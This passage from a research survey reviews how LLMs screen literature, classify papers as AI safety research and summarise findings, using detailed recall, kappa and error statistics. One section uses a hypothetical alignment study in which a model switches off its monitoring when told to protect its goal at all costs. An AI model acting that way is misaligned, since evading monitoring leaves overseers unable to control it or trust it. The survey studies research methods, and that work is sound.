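A model's confidence may still be useful for deciding which records to send to a more expensive model. In *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) screened 9,515 records from ten medical reviews with a cheap model and sent decisions below 0.9 confidence to a stronger one. Re-evaluating these records, 13% of the total, cost about $4 and raised average F1 from 0.552 to 0.563. Giving the cheap model examples similar to each record had improved F1 much more, from 0.458 with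 no examples to 0.552. This method doesn't re-evaluate errors made with high confidence, so someone should also check a random sample of the confident rejections.

### Errors in the human labels

All these scores treat human decisions as correct, but some of the apparent errors are human mistakes. The scores also depend on which human decision is used as the reference. In the smaller of Godhwani and Benrimoh's reviews, gpt-5 found 57% of the papers that people had kept after reading abstracts, but 90% of those in the finished review. The human reviewers later rejected most of the papers it had missed.

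| Test | Tool | Scored against | Recall | Precision | WSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godhwani and Benrimoh, smaller review | gpt-5 | Finished review | 90% | 41% | 74% |
| Godhwani and Benrimoh, psychosis review | gpt-5 | Finished review | 52% | 16% | 49% |
| Zabaleta and Lin | Voting, set for recall | Abstract screening | 100% | 28% | 90% |
| Yamoah and colleagues | Fine-tuned small model | Abstract screening | 91% | 3% | 77% |
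| Huotala and colleagues, full dataset | GPT-4o | Abstract screening | 66% | 40% | 46% |

The software engineering figures would probably look better if scored against the finished reviews. Some of the labels are also odd. In three of the 24 reviews, the authors had marked over 70% of the records as relevant, and the models found between 15% and 26% of them. In one, the models did worse than chance, which suggests that the labels didn't match the written criteria more than that the models read poorly. But leaving out all three reviews raises average recall only from about 52% to 59%.

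Huotala and colleagues accept that some labels are wrong but doubt that this explains the weak results. They cite a 2026 study by Mäntylä and colleagues in which the researchers who had written the original reviews screened new papers by hand and examined where LLMs went wrong. The LLMs again performed modestly. In an earlier test, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 screened about as well as master's students, so part of the difficulty may come from the abstracts and criteria.

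High agreement between human screeners doesn't show that their labels are reliable. In Yamoah and colleagues' study, three people labelled the same 273 records and agreed on more than 99% of them, so they disagreed on at most two. But if 2% of those records were relevant, as in the whole collection, only five or six were relevant, and two disagreements could involve a large share of them. A better check is to have an expert reread the records where the tool and the human label differ, without knowing which decision was the tool's. This catches human mistakes, but not those the tool also made.

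### What should transfer to alignment

Medical reviews usually define relevance by population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). A review might include trials of adults with type 2 diabetes that compare metformin with a placebo and measure blood sugar. An abstract usually states all four, and two doctors will mostly agree on whether it does. An alignment review might cover papers on "whether AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend". A screener must then decide whether work on steerability counts, and can't determine that from the abstract.

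When screening software engineering papers, the models agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper's topic was the quality of code comments (AC1 of 0.97). They agreed far less on whether a paper on technical debt, the later work created by quick fixes in software, dealt with prioritising that debt or only mentioned this in the introduction (0.26). Alignment reviews often require this second kind of judgement, because many machine learning papers mention safety only as motivation.

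Clearer wording doesn't always help with such criteria. One review of software prototyping excluded papers that weren't in English or that described prototypes "without considering methodological perspectives". Huotala and colleagues split this into two criteria. Agreement on the language criterion became perfect, but agreement on the other was 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 for the original combined criterion.

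Recall figures from medical reviews are a poor guide to recall in alignment reviews, and they vary a good deal even within medicine. Among the tests that Huotala and colleagues summarise, GPT-3.5 kept 97% of relevant medical papers but rejected only 38% of irrelevant ones, while GPT-4 kept 76% of the relevant papers in six clinical reviews. Other patterns should transfer better because they depend less on the subject. Prompts that favour inclusion will probably raise recall but leave more papers to read, different models will make some of the same errors, and results will differ between reviews.

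None of these tests screened alignment papers, so we can only guess where recall for alignment would fall between SciLitBench's near-complete recall and the 40% to 65% typical of SESR-Eval. Recall could plausibly match SciLitBench's in a review with a narrow technical question, such as which papers train probes to detect deception, but probably not in a review of alignment as a whole. Forum posts add to the uncertainty because they often lack abstracts, and the SESR-Eval and Liu tests dropped records without them.

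A team can measure recall on its own question by first labelling a random sample of records. If a tool finds all of 59 relevant papers, its true recall is probably at least 95%, because a tool with lower recall would find all 59 less than 5% of the time. If 3% of the records are relevant, the team needs to label about 2,000 to get 59 relevant papers. Tuning the prompt on the same sample would make the recall estimate too high. It also helps to have two people label the sample and record which disagreements come from the definition of alignment, because a better model can't resolve those.

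## Classifying papers as alignment research

Counting alignment papers or tracking the field's growth requires deciding which papers count as alignment research. Four projects have automated this decision for "AI safety", a broader label that usually includes alignment, but none has a main class for alignment alone. Their counts seem to differ more because of their definitions than because of mistakes, so a count is hard to interpret without its definition.

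### How the four classifiers work

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracks research trends in a private corpus of over 280 million articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, separate models first identify the articles about AI, and a classifier then labels which of those are AI safety research. To build the classifier, staff wrote a definition of AI safety research and applied it by hand to the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles.

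They then used a method called weak supervision, writing rules that each vote on whether an article is about safety. Of the 83 rules, 69 look for keywords, text patterns or dates, and the other 14 check whether an article falls into a cluster of similar texts. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%. The articles used for writing the rules received about five votes each on average. Software combined the votes into provisional labels, including for articles nobody had read. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) then learned from those labels.

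Roytburg's classifier, built for the *Mind the Gap!* study of co-authorship, also starts with keywords. The study collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords drawn from surveys of the two fields. The safety list includes "reward hacking" and "guardrails", but also "testing" and "validation". The search found 11,831 papers with at least one keyword. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then processed these in batches of eight and kept the 6,442 whose main contribution it classified as safety or ethics.

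The final labels come from the keywords, not from Gemini. A paper counts as safety if all its matches are on the safety list, as ethics if they are all on the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. An ethics paper whose only match was "validation" would count as safety, even if Gemini had classified it as ethics.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports 2,328 safety papers among 55,794, a count from the AI Safety Research Tracker. The tracker uses an LLM, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rather than keywords to assign each paper one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The classes are safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. Each safety paper then gets one of 17 subtopics and a score out of seven for how centrally it addresses safety.

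Silva's two passes use similar classes and versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The first pass assigns each paper a class, which the second can't change even if the model would now assign a different one. The second pass scores how central the concern is to the paper, from 1 (a side note) to 3 (the primary goal). Dropping the papers that scored 1 left 2,182 safety papers out of 69,290.

### How well the classifiers follow their own definitions

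| Classifier | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Two human labels for each of 256 articles | 75% agreement |
| ETO | Classifier against human labels | 79.8% recall, 73.1% precision |
| Roytburg, keywords | Keyword matches against known papers | 90.67% recall, 41.3% false-positive rate for safety |
| Roytburg, Gemini filter | Gemini against two annotators on 120 papers | 0.91 and 0.94 agreement |
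| Silva, first pass | Two LLMs on whether to keep a paper | 98% agreement, kappa 0.89 |
| Silva, second pass | Two LLMs on whether the concern is central | 85% agreement, kappa 0.46 |
| Tracker | None reported | None |

ETO's human labellers agreed 75% of the time, which shows how hard the definition is to apply. If both labelled about 31% of the articles as safety research, they would agree 57% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.4.

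The estimate that about 31% of the test articles were about safety comes from the classifier's precision and recall, together with its F1 of 76.3% for safety articles and 82.5% averaged over safety and non-safety articles. The same scores imply that it wrongly accepted about 13% of the non-safety articles. The 73.1% precision on the test set is a poor guide to precision in the full corpus, because safety articles must be much rarer among AI articles in general. If they made up 5%, and the classifier made errors at the same rates, only 24% of the articles it labelled as safety would be about safety, and its count would be more than three times too high. The real precision is probably higher than 24%, because the hand-labelled set included articles from conferences and workshops close to safety, where irrelevant papers are harder to reject.

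Roytburg's keyword test was generous for a different reason. Its 75 known safety papers came from the same surveys as the keywords, so the keywords were likely to match them. The 41.3% false-positive rate is puzzling, because only 13% of all NeurIPS papers matched any keyword in the main run. Perhaps the test counted ethics papers containing safety keywords as false positives.

The Gemini filter did well, though not quite as well as *Mind the Gap!* suggests. The paper reports a kappa of 0.925 between the two human annotators, but that is exactly 111 out of 120, the raw share of papers on which they agreed. The figures for agreement with Gemini, 0.91 and 0.94, are likewise 109 and 113 out of 120. Gemini kept about 54% of the papers it read, so the actual kappas would be around 0.8 to 0.9. All 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the test doesn't cover safety papers without one.

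Silva compared DeepSeek's labels with those of Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, which received the same prompts. One of the study's authors then read the papers on which the models disagreed. In the first pass, this reader sided with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases, each time because DeepSeek had kept a paper it should have dropped, a kind of error the prompt encouraged. When the models disagreed about whether the concern was central, the reader sided with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases, which suggests that the labels are better than a kappa of 0.46 implies. However, the reader did not check papers on which both models agreed, so this test can't detect mistakes they share.

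The Tracker's developers revised their prompt until it fitted their criteria, but they report no accuracy figure. They publish the prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper, so others could test its accuracy. The database described earlier, built from about 350 starting papers, has no measured error rate either. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* reports switching from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6 to save money, so different models labelled different papers.

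### The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Roytburg covered many of the same conferences, so Silva could compare their labels paper by paper. Of the 5,446 papers Roytburg had kept from those conferences, 4,317 matched a title in Silva's collection.

| Roytburg's label | Papers | Silva: safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
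| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |

Silva classified as safety only about 514 of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg did. This count overstates the overlap because it uses Silva's first-pass labels, and the second pass removed 31% of all safety papers. The comparison may also use a different version of Roytburg's labels than the published totals do, since the prompt in *Mind the Gap!* has no explainability category.

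Silva put about 2,490 of the papers that Roytburg labelled safety or ethics in one of those two classes, and the studies chose the same class for 89% of them. Most of the disagreement is about whether a paper belongs in either class. This disagreement is small at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where Silva put 96.6% of Roytburg's safety and ethics papers in one of the two classes. It is larger at NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference, where the figure was 37.3%.

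### Different definitions or mistakes?

The papers in the reliability column are there mostly because the two studies define safety differently. Roytburg counts robustness and explainability as safety. Silva puts them in a separate class when they concern narrow models, such as an image classifier that must cope with noisy photographs. The two studies could therefore label such a paper differently without any misreading.

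The general machine learning column is harder to interpret. Silva attributes it to papers that use safety vocabulary in another sense, such as those on conservative reinforcement learning, which trains a system to be cautious about actions it has little experience of. But Roytburg traces AI safety partly to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda that includes safe exploration, so some of this work could reasonably count under the broader definition. One of the models may have misclassified other papers in the column. The 9.6% in the ethics column probably includes both kinds of disagreement, since topics such as social bias in language models are close to the boundary.

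Mistakes by Gemini can't explain most of the gap. One annotator disagreed with 11 of Gemini's decisions in a sample of 120. Even if all 11 were papers that Gemini had wrongly kept, they would be about 17% of the kept papers in that sample. At that rate, Gemini would have wrongly kept roughly 320 of the 1,882 papers, but Silva placed about 1,190 of the 1,882 outside both safety and ethics.

Comparing the studies in the other direction reveals errors that the definitions don't explain. Silva's final count includes 900 safety papers from 2020 to 2024, years that both studies cover, but only about 680 of the matched papers were safety papers in Silva's first pass. At least 220 of the 900, about a quarter, therefore have no match among the papers Roytburg kept. Differences in titles may have prevented some matches, but Roytburg's broader definition should include nearly everything in Silva's narrower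 one, so the keywords or Gemini probably missed many of the rest. For example, a paper on sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying a model's internal workings, might not contain "interpretability" or any other published keyword.

To measure the two causes properly, someone could judge a sample of papers from each cell of the table by both definitions. Papers that fit only one definition would count as differences of definition, and papers that don't fit the definition of the study that included them would count as mistakes. Silva's human check doesn't separate the two causes, because it covered only disagreements between two models using the same prompt.

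High agreement within a study doesn't make its counts comparable with another study's, because agreement measures how consistently each study applies its own definition. Roytburg's annotators judged papers by Roytburg's definition, and Gemma followed Silva's prompt. If one study counts robustness work as safety research and another doesn't, both could have a kappa of 1 and still report very different numbers of safety papers.

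### Broad and narrow definitions

ETO defines AI safety research as work "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" with minimal harmful side effects in real use. Silva's definition instead covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to guard against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control.

| Main topic of a paper | ETO | Roytburg | Silva |
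|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of an image classifier | Safety | Safety | Reliability |
| General insight into how a model reasons | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Social bias in a language model | Safety | Ethics | Usually ethics |
| Training that preserves privacy | Usually excluded | Ethics | Ethics |

ETO's definition is broad because its staff wanted to capture many plausible ideas of what safety means. Another argument for a broad definition is that a system that fails when its inputs change may do harm whatever its goals are, and that methods from robustness or explainability research may help with misalignment.

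A narrow definition is better for measuring how much work addresses the dangers that AI companies' safety frameworks focus on. Under a broad one, a large amount of ordinary reliability research could make misalignment look well covered. Silva chose the narrow definition because it determines which risks trigger action in those frameworks, but argues that it wrongly leaves out racial harm. Others might object that ETO's definition is too broad, because including bias and robustness makes catastrophic risk harder to see.

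ETO's definition is also narrower in some respects. It normally excludes research agendas and studies of the field itself, and policy papers and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to count. Labellers are supposed to leave out papers whose relevance is unclear. Alignment researchers often write agendas and conceptual papers, so a search that relied on ETO's labels could miss work they care about. This also matters outside ETO's own tools, because ETO's *Documentation* for an OpenAlex add-on describes labels from the same classifier.

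The boundary can also be drawn by a paper's source instead of its text. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted every paper at the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, as ethics, which gave 1,770 papers. Safety has no equivalent set of conferences, so they took 383 papers from an earlier dataset and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and some individual researchers, after removing papers that weren't about safety. The safety collection includes preprints that conference counts miss, but no blog posts.

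This method makes the ethics label easy to reproduce, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics collection leaves out machine learning and language processing conferences, where 66% of ethics papers appear by Silva's labels. Their safety and ethics collections are almost the same size because of how they gathered the papers, so the sizes don't show that the fields are equally large. The collections are more useful for comparing topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields are concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so a review restricted to papers labelled safety could miss relevant work on these subjects.

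The best definition depends on the purpose. For a literature search, a broad label with a tag for each topic is safer, because the reader can narrow it later. For a claim about neglected risks, the number of papers under each tag matters more than the total. An automatic score for relevance to existential risk would help here, but the Tracker's developers found that LLMs judge this poorly and noted that people can also disagree about it.

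### Do the Tracker and Silva share a rubric?

The Tracker reports that safety papers made up 0.7% of accepted papers in 2020 and 6.1% in 2025. Silva's figures are 0.5% and 6.4%. The two projects used very similar methods, so their agreement supports the counts less strongly than it would if they had worked independently.

The full name of the safety class is "AI safety (frontier & misalignment)" in the Tracker and "AI Safety: Frontier & Misalignment" in Silva's appendix. Both projects also combine truthfulness, reliability and explainability in one class, an unusual grouping. All 17 of the Tracker's subtopics appear among Silva's 19. The Tracker scores centrality out of seven, while Silva's second pass records three scores with maximums of three, two and two, which also total seven. Both projects use DeepSeek Flash models.

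The most likely explanation is a shared rubric or a common source. This is an inference, since Silva doesn't cite the Tracker and attributes the subtopics to published research agendas. Comparing the full prompts would settle the question. Until someone does, the similar percentages are better evidence that the method's results are stable than that they are correct. Silva's ten conferences also include all three of the Tracker's.

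### Labels for subtopics

The two projects seem to agree about how much safety research concerns attacks on models, but they divide it differently between red-teaming and adversarial robustness. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, makes up 12% of the Tracker's safety papers and 19% of Silva's. Adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand such attacks, makes up 13% and 6% respectively. Together, the two labels cover 25% of the safety papers in both projects.

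Classification is even less reliable for rare subtopics, as the counts of control papers showed earlier. Silva found four catastrophic-risk topics, including control, almost absent from conferences. They make up 1.3% of Silva's safety papers but 4.3% of the Tracker's (101 papers). More than half of those 101 papers evaluate dangerous capabilities. Silva may have classified some similar papers under two subtopics that the Tracker lacks, harm evaluations and auditing.

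When DeepSeek and Gemma sorted papers into Silva's broader subtopic groups, they agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. Silva gives no figure for the individual subtopics, but evidence from other fields suggests that agreement would be lower. *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining* (Shahi and Hummel, 2026) tested how well LLMs could place papers in a three-level taxonomy using only titles and abstracts. The models did well on broad domains, but chose the right topic at the finest level only about half the time. The task was harder because some topics overlapped, and safety subtopics overlap too. A paper on training a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) could reasonably count as alignment training, safeguards or adversarial robustness.

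Someone looking for papers on a subtopic should therefore search the neighbouring labels too. Allowing several labels per paper would help more than asking the model to choose the single best one.

### Titles and abstracts as the only evidence

All four classifiers work mainly from titles and abstracts, and sometimes from the title alone. In ETO's whole corpus, 51% of articles have no abstract, though the share among AI articles may well be lower. Roytburg had no abstracts for 5% of NeurIPS papers, so those papers had to match a keyword in the title.

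Even a complete abstract shows only how authors chose to present their work. An author may mention safety to make a routine result sound important, or describe a method for making a model follow its users' wishes only as "steerability". Silva acknowledges that the counts describe what researchers in each field choose to put forward. The counts leave out any concern that appears only in the body of a paper.

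This makes it hard to explain the growth in safety papers. The Tracker's developers searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations, programmes and funders. They found such links for five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. Most of the growth therefore came from authors outside the established safety community. They may have started researching safety, or begun describing their existing research in safety terms. Titles and abstracts don't show which, but comparing the same authors' earlier and later papers might.

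### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

Labels also affect conclusions about authors. Roytburg's finding that 83.1% of co-authorship links stay within safety or within ethics depends on the keyword labels. The study labeled each author based on their papers and linked co-authors, excluding anyone with only one paper.

Roytburg reports that 73.5% of safety authors' links are with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links are with other ethics authors. For every 100 links between two safety authors, this implies about 36 links between the fields and 77 between two ethics authors. The overall share within a field is then

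(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%.

This matches the published figure exactly, but only if the calculation excludes every link involving an author with a mixed label. Including any of those links would lower the result. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network (2,328 of 4,564 people). The finding therefore shows that researchers who work in only one field mostly collaborate within it, not that over 80% of all collaborations are within one field.

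That is still well above the roughly 50% expected if single-field authors paired up at random. But other results in the same study make the divide look smaller. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% within ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, compared with 52.9% when Roytburg shuffled the labels at random, so most of that dependence on a few people would exist in this network even without a split between safety and ethics.

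### What growth figures can support

Growth rates measured within one study are more reliable than comparisons of totals from different studies, because the definition and the classifier stay the same. If a classifier misses 20% of safety papers every year, the growth rate is unaffected.

False positives can make a field's growth look smaller than it is, even if the classifier's error rates stay constant. Suppose the true share of safety papers rises twelvefold, from 0.5% to 6%. If a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly accepts 0.5% of all other papers, the measured share rises only about sixfold, from about 0.95% to 5.9%. False positives make up over half of the early count but only about 8% of the later one.

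Small starting numbers add to the uncertainty. The Tracker's 25-fold rise in share, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, starts from nine papers. If four of those were wrongly included, the rise would be 45-fold. Incomplete data for the final year can also be misleading. The number of safety and ethics papers in Roytburg's collection falls from 1,871 in 2024 to 1,275 in 2025, but only because the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available.

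The choice of definition can also produce some of the measured growth in safety research. Silva counts adversarial robustness as reliability when the target is a narrow vision model, but as safety when it is a language model or an agent. If a researcher published the same kind of attack on an image classifier in 2020 and on a chatbot in 2025, Silva would count only the second paper as safety, while both would count under ETO's definition. The resulting growth reflects a real change in which systems people study, but not necessarily more effort to make AI safe.

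This casts little doubt on the claim that safety's share of papers at these conferences has risen severalfold since 2020. In both the Tracker and Silva, the share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to about 4%. Although the two partly share a method, an error in it would be unlikely to produce such a large jump.

Claims about how the field's interests have changed are weaker. In the Tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subtopic from 2020 to 2022, and then interpretability overtook it. Silva reports nearly the opposite trend, with research on understanding models falling from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking and constraining them grew. The early years contain so few papers that a different rule for classifying robustness papers could reverse the trend. Silva also writes that agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed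 systems, "almost disappeared". Its share fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of papers rose from about six to about eight.

Silva's finding that safety overtook ethics in 2025 is similarly fragile. The difference was only 69 papers (1,282 against 1,213), so reclassifying some of the work on privacy or social bias could reverse the order. The comparison would hardly make sense under ETO's definition, which counts much of the research on bias as safety.

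## Summaries, syntheses and the references they cite

An AI system can find and sort papers well but still describe them incorrectly. It might report a result that a paper doesn't contain, or attribute a real result to the wrong paper.

### How a system writes a cited report

Deep research systems usually split the writing among several LLM agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems: AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, a search engine returns web pages, and a searcher agent copies or summarises passages from them. A researcher agent extracts claims from this material and combines them into notes, marking the source after each claim. An orchestrator then assembles the final report.

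AI-Q's orchestrator normally works from the notes, not the pages. If a note combines claims from two papers in one sentence but keeps only one citation marker, the orchestrator can't detect that one paper's claims have lost their citation.

To find out where errors arise, Hirsch and colleagues sampled 110 to 200 sentences or passages from most agents and had GPT-5 mini compare each with the material the agent had received. They counted a claim as a mistake if that material didn't support it or if its citation was missing or incomplete.

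| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy passages from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarise one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarise all pages from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Write a chapter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assemble the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

These rates are approximate, because GPT-5 mini's judgments matched human ones on only 76% of 50 test sentences. But the jump between describing one page and combining several is too large to be explained by errors in those judgments. Nor can it be explained by a weaker model doing the combining, at least in MS-Agent, which uses its weakest model to write the single-page summaries.

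AI-Q's citations supported 64.5% of its claims, and two small changes each raised that share. Replacing the notes with the original passages raised it to 69.7%, and telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. The standard errors are about four percentage points, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The results still support keeping a separate record for each paper and letting the final writer see it.

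### Five ways a summary can fail

Suppose an alignment paper tested one model in a simulated office. When the prompt told the model to protect its goal at any cost, it switched off its monitoring in 12 of 100 runs. Without that instruction, it never did. An AI summary could misrepresent this paper in several ways.

| Failure | What the summary might contain |
|---|---|
| Omission | The 12 runs, but not the runs without the instruction |
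| Overgeneralization | "AI models switch off their monitoring" |
| Misread result | "12% of the models tested switched off their monitoring" |
| False consensus | "Researchers agree that models resist monitoring", although a second team found no such behaviour |
| Bad citation | A correct sentence that cites an invented paper, or a real one that never ran this test |

The overgeneralized sentence omits the model, the setting and the prompt. Anyone who compared it with the paper would notice the omission immediately, but people use summaries so that they don't have to read the paper.

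### Omissions and the choice of papers

A system with a complete set of papers may still use only some of them. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, collected 280 papers on how food systems become sustainable. Two researchers rated them all and agreed on the 31 most relevant. Claude's top 31 included only six of those, or about 20%. Two random lists of 31 from the same 280 papers would share three or four.

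The researchers also disagreed with each other. Kappa between their individual ratings was 0.31, compared with 0.17 between one of them and Claude, and about zero between the other and ChatGPT. Because they agreed on their list through discussion, the study doesn't show how much two independent human lists would have overlapped.

Claude then wrote a 1,500-word review from each list. The review based on its own choices was politically neutral and built around the field's dominant theory. The other, based on the researchers' choices, emphasised power and colonial history and criticised the dominant theory without explaining it, though nobody had asked for a slant in either review. Lahlou and colleagues conclude that LLMs pull reviews toward mainstream views. They attribute this to the training data and to companies training models to avoid controversy.

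The evidence for that pull is limited. It comes from one topic, and the researchers' list included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, so Claude's list would look mainstream beside it even if Claude had no particular bias. The study shows more convincingly that the choice of papers can determine what a review concludes. If an AI system chose mostly papers on training with human ratings, its review of alignment could make such training look like most of the field.

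Claude also left 11 of the researchers' 31 papers out of the review it wrote from them. One researcher spent eight hours finding the gaps and adding the missing work. The 1,500-word limit probably contributed, since it left fewer than 50 words for each paper. Anyone can detect such omissions by comparing the review's reference list with the list of papers supplied.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models, on the literature about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. An earlier human review had found 102 articles that mention it, of which 18 discuss it in depth. Three tools received all 102 articles and the same detailed prompt.

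| Tool | Model | Words written | Articles cited | In-depth articles cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,919 | 27 | 13 of 18 |
| NotebookLM | Gemini 3.5 | 3,624 | 41 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 7,480 | 79 | 18 of 18 |

Four of the five in-depth articles that Codex left out dated from 2020 or later, a pattern that would be serious in a field as young as alignment. Claude Code avoided such gaps by citing most of the collection, but its text was twice as long.

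When the tools had to find the articles themselves, they found many more when a university library login gave them access to publishers. With the login, Codex went from 42 to 82 of the 102 articles, and Claude Code went from 15 to 79. Such access probably matters less for alignment, where most papers are free to read.

A summary can also cite a paper but omit its limitations, which usually makes the paper's findings sound broader than they are. The models in SciLitBench missed most of the limitations.

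### Overgeneralization

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original abstracts or articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category without saying how many ("the drug is effective" instead of "the drug helped most of the patients tested")
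- moved a result from the past tense to the present
- turned a finding into a recommendation

In one abstract, a diabetes drug at two specific doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this by calling the drug an effective and safe treatment option, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

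Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of their summaries had one, both with a plain request for a summary and with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have caused it, but they didn't test this. Reducing the randomness of the output worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the lowest setting than at a typical one.

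Claude models did best, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had 40 broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts, and a sample of 100 may have been too small to confirm the difference.

Experts who summarise research professionally did much better than the LLMs. Peters and Chin-Yee compared LLM summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The LLM summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

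The error count includes some trivial changes, such as "coffee did not increase" becoming "coffee does not increase". The models are from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The examples are more useful than the rates because they show which words tend to disappear. Alignment results depend heavily on such words, since a model's behaviour can change with one sentence in the prompt.

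Claims about the alignment literature itself can lose their scope in the same way. For example, Silva found that conference papers rarely focus on catastrophic risks, but a summary that shortened this to "almost nobody studies catastrophic risks" would be false.

A simple precaution is to make the system fill in a table with columns for the model, setting, prompt and number of runs before it writes any prose, because missing details are easier to notice in a table than in prose.

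### Misread results

*PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether chatbots could do basic research tasks through their ordinary web interfaces. People checked every answer. The table shows how often each chatbot failed.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give citations for 3 named papers | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Give citations for 10 named papers | 98% | 78% | 48% |
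| Check 3 claims, each against a linked paper | 18% | 12% | 14% |
| Check 10 claims, each against a linked paper | 63% | 72% | 54% |

An answer failed if any part of it was wrong or missing, so longer requests were bound to fail more often, but this explains only part of the increase. If GPT-5's error rate per paper had stayed the same, its failure rate would have risen from 9% for three papers to about 27% for ten, but it rose to 78%. GPT-5 mostly returned too few citations, while Gemini filled the gaps with false details. Asking about one paper at a time avoids much of this problem.

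The chatbots did worst at copying details from a single paper, such as a caption and the last sentence of the introduction. They failed in 72% to 91% of cases, often by returning a sentence from the abstract or another website's paraphrase of the caption. Wu and colleagues found that the chatbots tended to read whatever the search displayed first and stop once that seemed sufficient.

Most of the failures in checking claims came from this shallow reading. When the same models received the full text directly, they failed on only 1% to 3% of the three-claim requests. A researcher who already has the papers should therefore upload them instead of pasting links.

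Researchers also lose details. Al Kalbani and colleagues summarise Wu and colleagues' results as accuracy of 20% to 88%, but the published success rates run from 2% to 98%. The narrower range fits only the reading tasks, with three claims per request.

The newer tools in the Spanish plume test copied text almost perfectly. They had to supply a quotation for each article, and all 100 from Codex and all 101 from Claude Code appeared word for word in the right article. NotebookLM altered seven of its 101. The tools were much worse at judging whether an article covered the term in depth. All three recognised the 18 in-depth articles, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as in-depth. An alignment review with this fault would count many papers that only mention deception in their introductions as research on deception.

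Checking only the numbers in a review can miss errors, because a correct number may be used to support a wrong conclusion. In one of Lahlou and colleagues' reviews, Claude correctly reported that nature conservation provided less than 10% of income for 81% of participating Dutch farms. It then used this to question whether market-based approaches were viable, whereas the original paper had used the figures to show that subsidies were essential.

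### False consensus

Each tool in the Spanish plume test also had to describe where the literature agrees. The prompt said not to call anything a consensus unless the articles showed it, and to list contradicting sources for each theme. Despite these clear instructions, NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", and the two experts who scored the texts, without knowing which tool had written which, criticized all three as overconfident about where the literature agrees.

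The experts otherwise found the texts fairly accurate, with average accuracy scores from 3.6 to 4.3 on a scale of 1 to 5. But they disagreed about quality. One, who had led the original human review, clearly preferred Claude Code and gave it 4.3 overall. The other scored all three between 2.8 and 2.9 and found little insight in any of them.

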